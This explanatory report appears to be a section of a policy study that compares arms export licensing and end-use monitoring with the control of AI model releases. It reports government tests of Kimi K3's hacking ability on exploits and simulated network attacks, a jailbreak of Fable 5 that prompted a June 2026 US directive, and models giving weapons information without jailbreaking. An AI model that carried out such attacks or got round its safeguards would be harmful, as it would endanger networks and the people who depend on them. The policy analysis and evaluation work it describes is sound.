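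Four days before Kimi K3's weights came out, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its two exercises, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

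The other exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, and the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between under 1 per cent and about 45 per cent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, since it had no defenders and the designers had built a route through it. Still, the institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a foothold.

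The American models were tested with safeguards switched off, so their scores measure what the models can do, not what a customer would get. For K3 there is little difference, because its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the attacks, and anyone with the skill could have removed them once the weights were public. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model.

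The same institute estimated that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. K3 has since fallen behind other open models. In a later test on simulated corporate networks by Vals, an AI evaluation company, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI's Daybreak, a hacking model open only to trusted partners, completed 81 per cent. K3 completed 37.6 per cent and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.2 per cent, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). Vals put the cost of an attack at two to three dollars with the DeepSeek model and 17 to 46 dollars with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

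Criminals have already used published models. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source Chinese program for testing network defences, running on a DeepSeek model. One case does not show a general shift among criminals to the newest open models, and K-News, drawing on an article in *Wired*, notes that hackers often prefer older models, open or closed, because they are cheaper and easier to use.

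Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for military questions on a published Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. Like Bulgaria with its mortar rounds, Meta could do little else.

The military tool built on Llama was a diversion because it violated Llama's terms. Most K3 users got the model without any diversion, because Moonshot chose to release it to everyone. The closest arms cases are the 44 in which a manufacturing country supplied the weapons directly, since those suppliers also wanted the transfer to happen. But those weapons went to groups with no right to receive them, while downloading K3 is lawful, and the people who download it include hospitals, universities and security teams as well as whoever attacked the banks. The law could change,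 as Sharma reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models.

There is also no agreed standard for developers to meet before they publish a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, describes large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries.

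### The case for openness

Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's models is a good example of what open weights are for. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face's security team had contained the intrusion and begun to reconstruct it, using open-source models that it ran itself. One of these was an open-weight model from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

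AISI warns about misuse but also acknowledges the benefits of open models. An organisation can run an open model privately, without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. The organisation pays only for computing, and its systems can depend on the model because the developer cannot change or retire it. Safety researchers need model weights for some kinds of work, including some of AISI's own.

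Without open models, many countries would have to depend on models that others control. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that cloud companies rent out, in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips that AI needs. A government without these chips can still download a smaller open model and adapt it to its own language and laws. It can also keep using that model whatever happens abroad, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its two most advanced models at short notice after a US directive in June 2026.

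Sharma accepts that a downloaded model gives a country real control but thinks this control covers too little. The country still depends on foreign chips, cloud services and trained engineers, and above all on the next release, which the developer may decide not to publish. On this view, open weights reduce dependence as long as a country can change suppliers cheaply. Some Southeast Asian projects have built on a mixture of American and Chinese models to keep that option open.

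Gomes also argues that restriction can backfire. If governments close off monitored access to good models without offering an alternative, people will move to foreign providers, smuggled chips and unmonitored copies, and the authorities will see less than before. The evidence is indirect. It includes chip smuggling after the American export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion has outweighed what the restrictions prevented. The office workers in the survey were also mostly not the people that a restriction on dangerous models is meant to stop.

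In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter arguing that open weights spread access, encourage competition and support economic growth. By Sharma's count, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations also backed it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because it sells the chips their users would need. Huang envisaged cheap, specialised open models alongside more powerful ones that companies would reserve for the hardest problems, and did not ask for every model to be open.

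The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, replied in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that attackers generally gain more than defenders from equal access. For example, it said, an advanced model might help develop a vaccine after an attack with a deadly pathogen, but many people would die in the meantime. The argument is strong for biology, where defence takes months. It is weaker for software, where a defender who gets the model first can find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it.

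The restricted release of Mythos was meant to give defenders a head start. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for organisations to strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available to anyone without safeguards. The Vals researchers concluded from their test results that open models are cancelling this advantage. Some specialists quoted by K-News caution that closed laboratories may have stronger, unannounced models, in which case the real gap is wider than the test suggests. Either way, even a developer that guards its weights perfectly controls only its own model, and how long this protection helps depends on what other developers publish.

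## Export licences

An arms manufacturer normally needs its government's permission to sell abroad. Officials decide whether the item requires a licence and, if so, whether the buyer should have it. AI developers have mostly chosen their own customers without asking permission. In June 2026 the US government briefly took that choice away from Anthropic for its two most capable models. This is the best evidence so far of how licensing works when applied to AI.

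### How officials reach a decision

An exporter usually starts by checking a control list. The most widely used lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which military and "dual-use" goods (civilian products with military uses) to control. An entry describes an item by its technical performance, so a machine tool may need a licence only if it cuts more precisely than a stated limit. Member states copy the lists into national law and make their own decisions about individual sales.

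An unlisted pump or chip can still end up in a weapon, so governments also have catch-all rules based on the buyer and the purpose. According to a 2026 analysis by Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, these rules usually require a licence for an unlisted item if it is going into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo.

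The US Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that a named item now needs a licence for certain destinations or users. The letter binds only that company, and the department does not have to publish it or invite comments first.

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids some arms exports outright, such as those that would break a UN embargo. For other exports, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security, or could be used in serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, in terrorism or in organised crime. Officials must also consider ways to reduce these risks, and must refuse the licence if an "overriding risk" remains.

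Diversion comes under Article 11 and is not one of the harms in Article 7. The exporting state must assess the risk of diversion and consider measures against it, from closer checks on the parties to refusing the export. In practice the two assessments overlap, since an official who expects rifles to be diverted to a militia must also think about what the militia will do with them. Article 11 covers complete weapons, from tanks to small arms, but not ammunition, although Conflict Armament Research's traced cases involved far more ammunition than weapons.

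In 2019, Bulgaria shipped the Emirati military mortar rounds that later turned up in Darfur. UN investigators had already reported that the UAE was supplying one side in Libya despite an embargo. An official could have refused the licence because of that report, or granted it on the reasoning that the UAE had a modern army with a plausible need for mortar rounds. Either decision would have been defensible, because the treaty does not define "overriding".

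### Western components in Russian weapons

The controls on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are the largest recent test of licensing. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others stopped sales of chips and much other equipment that Russia's arms industry needed. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and military systems contained at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. Russia had probably bought many of these before the invasion, and some were ordinary chips of the kind found in household appliances. The finding showed how much Russia depended on Western parts, but gave little evidence of how well the new controls worked.

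The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, found that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported $8.77 billion worth of the goods most useful on the battlefield, only about 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Imports had fallen sharply in the spring of 2022 and then recovered as traders found new routes. An American company might have a chip made in Asia and sell it to a distributor there, and a trading firm in mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the UAE would then send it on to Russia.

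The traders charged for this service. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 the prices of controlled goods from China rose by 87 per cent on average for Russian buyers, but by only 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere. Russia's prices therefore rose by about 72 per cent relative to everyone else's (1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72), so part of the apparent recovery in imports was due to higher prices. If the same premium had applied to everything in the KSE Institute's figure, a 10 per cent fall in spending would mean that the quantity fell by nearly half (0.90 ÷ 1.72 ≈ 0.52). This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different goods and years.

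Russia's output of some weapons rose despite export controls. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Russia had made 420 Kh-101 cruise missiles in the previous year, up from 56 in 2021. Chips are a small part of a missile's cost, so even a large markup on them will not change how many missiles a government at war orders. Production might have been even higher without the controls, but nobody can observe how much higher.

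The controls delayed Russia's chip purchases and made them more expensive but did not prevent them. A delay of several months is useful in a war, but not much use to a government that wants the item never to arrive. Chips are hard to control through licensing because they are tiny, made by the million, and sold legally almost everywhere. Russia has not had comparable success in buying Western fighter aircraft through Hong Kong.

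Licensing can fail for large, rare items too. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc, prohibited such sales, but the company got a licence by describing the machines as a simpler model. CoCom's members broadly agreed about their adversary and traded little with it. China is a far more important trading partner than the Soviet bloc was, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons, argues that controls on China are unlikely to be as powerful as their advocates expect.

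Commentators on American controls on AI chips, which smugglers partly evade, make compatible claims about the controls' effects and disagree mostly about how much a delay is worth. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that they slow China down, raise its costs and give the United States time to deploy its own AI faster. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power but argues that laboratories such as DeepSeek have adapted by making their algorithms more efficient. An essay in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, takes a middle position, arguing that controls gain time but no longer determine which country leads in AI.

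A further problem is that licensing can raise the cost of only the first copy of a weight file. A Russian missile factory pays the markup on every batch of chips, but someone who has obtained a weight file never needs to buy another.

### How existing rules reach models

Brockmann explains that officials can treat a model as "software" or as "technology". Software needs a licence if a list describes it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and it needs a licence only if it is "required" for reaching the performance that put the product on the list.

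If a company trains a model on infrared images so that a missile can recognise tanks, the model very probably needs a licence, because the missile is a listed item and the company built the model for it. A general chatbot that can also identify a tank in a photograph would normally fail both tests, because its developer did not design it for the missile and the missile can reach its listed performance without the chatbot.

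Between these extremes, Brockmann suggests looking for signs of intent at each stage of development. A basic learning algorithm has too many uses to count as "required" for any of them. Selecting and labelling training data for a particular task narrows the purpose, which may be fairly clear by the time the model is finished. Arms manufacturers often label their own data or commission a private data set, which makes classification easier. But this method works best on narrow models. The models that most worry governments can find software flaws because they are good at programming in general, so nobody had to design them for an attack.

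Control lists generally exempt software and information "in the public domain", along with basic scientific research. This spares universities and open-source programmers from constantly applying for licences, but it also lets a developer take a model outside the licensing system by publishing its weights. A government that wants a say in the model's release must therefore act before publication.

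Enforcement is also harder. A customs officer can check a crate's contents against its paperwork, but a file of model weights crosses the border over the internet without going through customs. Authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics, usually after the event, and on the exporter's own compliance staff. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

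Brockmann wants states to announce which uses of AI, such as fully autonomous weapons, should trigger controls, and to add sensitive applications like facial recognition to control lists. Military end-use rules could also cover high-risk destinations beyond the countries under UN embargo. Any change to the Wassenaar lists needs the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

### Intrusion software

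Governments have tried to license code before. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added entries for "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or run someone else's instructions. They wanted to stop companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The entries covered the systems used to build, deliver and command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the program that ends up on the victim's device.

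In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed rules to put this into effect. Security researchers objected that the technology entry would cover their ordinary work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often has to explain how to exploit it before the company can repair it, and the proposal could have required a licence for that explanation. The United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate, and in December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

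The controls had some effect on sellers. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general licence of Hacking Team, a surveillance company in Milan, so the company needed approval for individual sales outside Europe. But licensing stops only the sales that a government wants to stop. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but largely follows its lists, required licences for NSO Group, an Israeli company, to export its Pegasus spyware. Officials granted them, and some of the customers used Pegasus against journalists and opposition politicians.

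The hardest part of the intrusion-software rules was separating attack from defence, because both need the same knowledge. This problem arises in every conversation with a model that finds software flaws.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule, mostly about chips, that put model weights on the American export control list for the first time. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the new category covered only unpublished weights of models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

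The threshold could also rise. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the rule exempted any closed model that took less computing to train than the most advanced published one. In effect:

licence threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the operations used to train the most advanced published model

If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. A developer that built on a published model needed a licence only if its additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced published model. In this example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵.

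This design reflected the fact that requiring an export licence for a model does little when anyone can download an equally capable one. But it depended on officials knowing how much computation foreign developers had used, which the developers did not have to disclose. Training computation is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because algorithms keep improving.

The rule was never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, that it was withdrawing it. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with the countries in its lower tiers. That August, the White House's Michael Kratsios signalled that the administration also opposed controls on open-weight models (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)).

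### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026)). Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied export controls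 to a particular frontier model.

Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign nationals. A developer can see an account's payment details and roughly where its requests come from, but neither establishes the user's nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, but kept its older models available. Business customers also had to look for forgotten connections, since Greenberg Traurig warned that internal tools and automated agents might be sending requests to the two models without anyone logging in.

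The government's formal reason was diversion. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity information service, reports that the letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, foreign military intelligence. Officials worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

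The controls also had a more immediate cause. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that is right, the licence requirement was partly a way to put pressure on a supplier that officials no longer trusted. It was an odd response to a jailbreak, because American criminals can use one as easily as foreign spies can.

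Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the grounds for it. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

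The company conceded that narrower jailbreaks exist for every model and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It planned to make jailbreaks hard to produce and to catch the people who used them, and had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch them. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over a single narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

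Outsiders cannot tell who was right about the flaw, because Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing it down and the government did not publish its evidence. The argument about process is stronger, because an arms exporter that loses a licence can usually consult a published list and known criteria, whereas Anthropic said the letter it received gave no details of the concern.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting the model to a small group of partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. On 30 June, 18 days after the episode began, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts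 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

It is hard to say what the directive prevented. Any foreign military intelligence officers using the two models lost access for at least two weeks, along with all other users. Customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access. An essay in Lawfare, an American journal of national security law, rejects the idea that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

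Licensing of models continued after June. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a framework that amounts to a licensing system. The administration had not made the framework public by mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covered or whether a developer could still share those models with other governments.

### Whether hosted access is an export

American regulations define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export", which is why the June directive extended to Anthropic's foreign employees.

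Hosted access does not fit the definition of an export well, because the weights never leave the developer's machines. In guidance dating from 2009, the Commerce Department treated renting computing power over a network as a service, which the export regulations did not cover. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it. The Senate did not pass the bill.

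The other side can argue from the law's purpose, since a foreign intelligence service that can give Mythos 5 hacking tasks gains much of what it would gain from the file. It can also cite Cremean (2026), a law-review article on AI and the Export Control Reform Act, which describes export controls as restricting the movement of services as well as goods, technology, information and money. The regulations already restrict help that Americans give to foreign military intelligence. But that restriction is a weak basis for a ban that covered a Canadian student and Anthropic's own engineers.

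Another, narrower theory concerns the model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a detailed missile schematic is controlled information whether an engineer or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about weapons, without jailbreaking them. Every model produced information that probably needed a licence in at least one weapon category, although the testers did not build anything to check the answers.

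On this theory, the exporter is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be responsible even if a user tricked the model. The exemption for published information would not always protect the company. A model can combine scattered facts into something unpublished, and an answer to one customer is not a publication.

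Nobody could apply this rule to every conversation. Classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours. The result also depends on the reader's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be off limits to a Russian in Russia. The Just Security article therefore recommends concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and considering what foreign models already provide. The theory would also not justify the June directive, because most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with weapons.

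No court appears to have ruled on whether access is an export, and the withdrawal of the directive removed the most obvious test case.

### Whether weights are speech

Requiring a licence to publish weights raises a different objection in the United States, where the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government classed as a munition. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

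Free-speech protection fits model weights less naturally than it fits source code. Programmers read each other's source code, but nobody reads a file of 2.8 trillion numbers to learn what its author thinks. But nobody can read the groove of a vinyl record either, and the law protects what is recorded on it. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers model weights, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. In older cases about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and that the censor bear the burden of proof. Export licensing has little of this protection. Congress exempted it from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions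 in court, and the June letter took effect on the day Anthropic received it. A system with those protections would be slower to use against a dangerous model, but a court would be much less likely to strike it down.

### Controls after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Running a model takes resources that a government may be able to control. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs data-centre chips, which most users will rent from a hosting company instead of buying. A government could require licences for the chips, or require hosting companies under its jurisdiction to refuse certain foreign users. It could also restrict the skilled help that a foreign army might want in adapting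 the model.

These measures are weaker against small models, which run on ordinary computers, and against users who can go to a hosting company in another country. They also do nothing about misuse at home, as an earlier Just Security article against blanket controls on open models pointed out. The article adds that requiring licences for the models themselves would force developers to check every recipient's identity, and that models only approved people can download would no longer be open.

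### What a licence can do for each way of handing over a model

Licensing works best when one known buyer receives one delivery of an item that is hard to copy and that few others make. Among AI models, the closest case is one that a developer installs on a customer's own machines. The developer knows the recipient, and the government can refuse a licence or attach conditions about security and further copying before the file leaves. But a single leak can make the file available to anyone, as happened with LLaMA, so the licensing official has to trust every recipient.

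A licence naming particular organisations can work for hosted access, as the release of Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations showed. The developer can also shut off a customer whose licence the government revokes. A rule based on nationality can work only if the developer checks every user's identity, which is expensive for a mass-market product and does not stop users from reselling their accounts.

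A government can require an export licence for a device that contains a model. Governments already require one for armed drones and other listed weapons, whatever software they run. But a customs officer cannot tell which model is stored on an ordinary phone or commercial drone, and the owner can install a different model after the device arrives.

Published weights need no licence under the current exemption. A government could change this by requiring a licence before publication, if its courts allowed it. The requirement would bind only developers within its jurisdiction, so an American requirement would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3.

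## End-user promises and checks after delivery

Before a government approves an arms export, the buyer normally has to state in writing who will use the weapons and for what. This statement, the end-user certificate, is only a promise, so some exporters later send people to check whether the buyer has kept it. These visits should be useful because at least 78 per cent of the traced cases in Conflict Armament Research's typology began after a lawful delivery. But few governments make them regularly, and most of the public evidence about their results comes from the United States.

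### What the buyer promises

A typical certificate names the seller, the buyer and the end user, lists the goods and quantities, and carries an official's signature and stamp. The most important part is usually a promise not to pass the goods on without the exporter's consent. Certificates have no standard form, so an official who has never seen a genuine one from a particular country will struggle to recognise a false one. Conflict Armament Research analysed a sample of certificates from real deliveries and found "deeply inconsistent" practices, which it thinks increase the risk of illicit transfers.

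Recipients of American arms make up to four promises, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of Department of State End-Use Monitoring in Ukraine* (2023). They agree not to retransfer the equipment without written permission, to use it only for the agreed purposes, and to protect it about as well as the United States would. If the equipment comes from the American government rather than a company, they must also let inspectors see it for as long as it remains in service.

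Forgery is the easier problem, because an official can ask the supposed signatory whether the certificate is real. A telephone call would have exposed the *Otterloo* dealers, but it would not have helped in March 1999, when Ukraine sent 68 tonnes of weapons to Burkina Faso on a certificate that Burkina Faso's military had issued. UN investigators found that aircraft soon carried the weapons on to Liberia, whose president was arming rebels in Sierra Leone.

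Sometimes the seller takes part in the deception. Germany let the gunmaker Heckler & Koch sell rifles to Mexico but excluded several violent states from the deal. Thousands of rifles went to those states anyway, under certificates that named permitted states. In 2019 a Stuttgart court convicted two former employees and ordered the company to pay 3.7 million euros.

### What follows a broken promise

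Under American law, a country that commits a "substantial" violation of its end-user promises, judged by the quantity of arms or the gravity of the consequences, loses its eligibility for further arms until the president determines that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it will not happen again.

*U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined what happened to reports of possible violations. In February 2025 the Defense Department's list had 158 incidents. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and it could not show that it had assessed most of the others against the legal criteria. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old.

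Some of the neglected cases were serious. In April 2022 the State Department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was on file. The case was closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO he had never investigated it. Another official did not remember a 2020 report that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation.

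GAO also examined 12 incidents, each involving a different country. While those incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least 46 billion dollars in new arms sales to the 12 countries. Some of the allegations may have been minor or wrong, but this could not be checked for ten of them because the State Department had no record of its findings. In a separate case, the department confirmed an unauthorised transfer, paused aid to the country and spent millions of dollars elsewhere.

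Governments show this leniency partly because a penalty also hurts the country that imposes it. Governments sell arms to win and keep allies. A Defense Department official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship.

### Blue Lantern: checks on commercial sales

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks weapons that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers. The department's Defense Trade Controls Policy office runs the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

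Staff first compare the names on each licence application with a watch list. In fiscal 2025 the list had about 295,000 entries and produced 173,514 name matches. Staff then choose which sales to check, looking for unfamiliar companies, sensitive technology, unstable destinations and odd shipping routes. Embassy staff in the buyer's country make the enquiries. Before the State Department issues a licence, they try to confirm that the buyer exists, ordered the goods and can store them safely. After delivery, they ask whether the goods arrived and how the buyer is using them. An unfavourable result can lead the department to refuse the licence, remove a company from it, add a name to the watch list or pass the case to its enforcement office.

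The State Department's inspector general reported that the department's Blue Lantern checks typically cover under 2 per cent of sales. In fiscal 2022 the department approved more than 18,000 exports and made 305 checks, 115 of which included enquiries before licensing.

In fiscal 2025 the programme closed more than 350 cases, 27 per cent of them unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm that summarises the department's annual reports. In the previous year it closed 341, 123 of them (36 per cent) unfavourable. The table gives the main reasons for unfavourable results from the firm's summaries for 2024 and 2025.

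| Reason for an unfavourable result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about a party, or an unreliable one | 27 | 29 |
| No confirmation of the order or delivery | 10 | 20 |
| No confirmation that a party exists | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| A party missing from the licence | 22 | not listed |
| Unauthorised re-export or retransfer | 4 | not listed |

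These figures are not a diversion rate, because staff choose sales that already look suspicious and most unfavourable results do not establish diversion. The proportion of problems among all sales is probably much lower. In 2024 the checks found only four unauthorised retransfers, about 1 per cent of the cases closed, although a company that refuses to answer may be hiding one.

The fall from 36 to 27 per cent is hard to interpret for the same reason. Buyers may have become more honest, or staff may have chosen different sales to check. Results for single regions are even less informative. The unfavourable share for sub-Saharan Africa fell from 40 to 10 per cent, but only about 1 per cent (roughly three) of the 292 checks begun in 2024 were there. In fiscal 2021 and 2022, slightly under a third of cases were unfavourable, so the longer record looks fairly stable.

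### Golden Sentry: counting by serial number

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the American government itself sells or gives away. For most equipment, embassy staff make at least one routine check every quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. On one such visit, an official noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the recipient had moved them to a unit not authorized to have them.

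Sensitive items such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices get "enhanced" monitoring. Inspectors assess the storage site's security once a year and check each item against a list of serial numbers. One official told GAO that he also checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

The first count is due within 90 days of an item's entry in the database, and each later count within 365 days of the last. An item not counted by its deadline becomes delinquent. It may be missing, or it may be safely in storage but uncounted.

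#### Ukraine

The difference between delinquent and missing mattered a great deal in Ukraine. The American embassy in Kyiv closed when Russia invaded in February 2022. Its staff could not count anything until July, when they began checking shipments at transit hubs in neighbouring countries. Limited counts inside Ukraine resumed in October. In late 2022 the Defense Department agreed that Ukrainian forces could do the counting themselves, partly with barcode scanners, and report the results.

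By June 2023, 60 per cent of the closely monitored items, worth 1 billion dollars, were delinquent. By May 2024 the share had fallen to 12 per cent, worth 200 million dollars, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). The total value of such items had grown from 1.7 to 2.6 billion dollars, so the delinquent share by value was about 8 per cent.

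Much of the improvement came from correcting records. Ukrainian troops had fired many of the missiles in 2022 and 2023 without noting the serial numbers, so the missiles stayed on the overdue list until the army began reporting what it had used. Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and American officials thought troops had probably fired many of them. But a missile that a soldier sold in 2022 would look the same in the database as one that a soldier fired.

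Ukrainian forces also mistakenly reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, and later found them in their stores.

Weapons donated by other countries were harder to track. A government needs the State Department's consent to give Ukraine American-made missiles from its own stock. The department approved such donations, but it had no agreement to notify the officials who kept the database. As a result, 30 per cent of the closely monitored items that reached Ukraine this way had no inventory data. More counting in Ukrainian depots would not have fixed this failure to share information between two American departments.

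#### Israel

The Pentagon had records for 69 per cent of the closely monitored items in Israel before the war began in October 2023, but for only 44 per cent by November 2024, according to Noury's Defense News article on the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already sent much of the equipment into operations.

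The audit warned that adversaries might obtain the untracked weapons but did not find that they had. Still, in both wars the counts were least complete when weapons were arriving fastest and troops were using them immediately. Ukraine's records became more complete after its army took over the counting, but this meant relying on the recipient's own reports.

### Inspections by Switzerland and Germany

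Switzerland sold about 225,000 hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates in 2003 and 2004. The Emirates gave some of them to Jordan, and in 2012 a Swiss newspaper published a photograph of one in Syria. The Swiss government then began inspecting exported war material and requiring buyers to accept visits from its officials.

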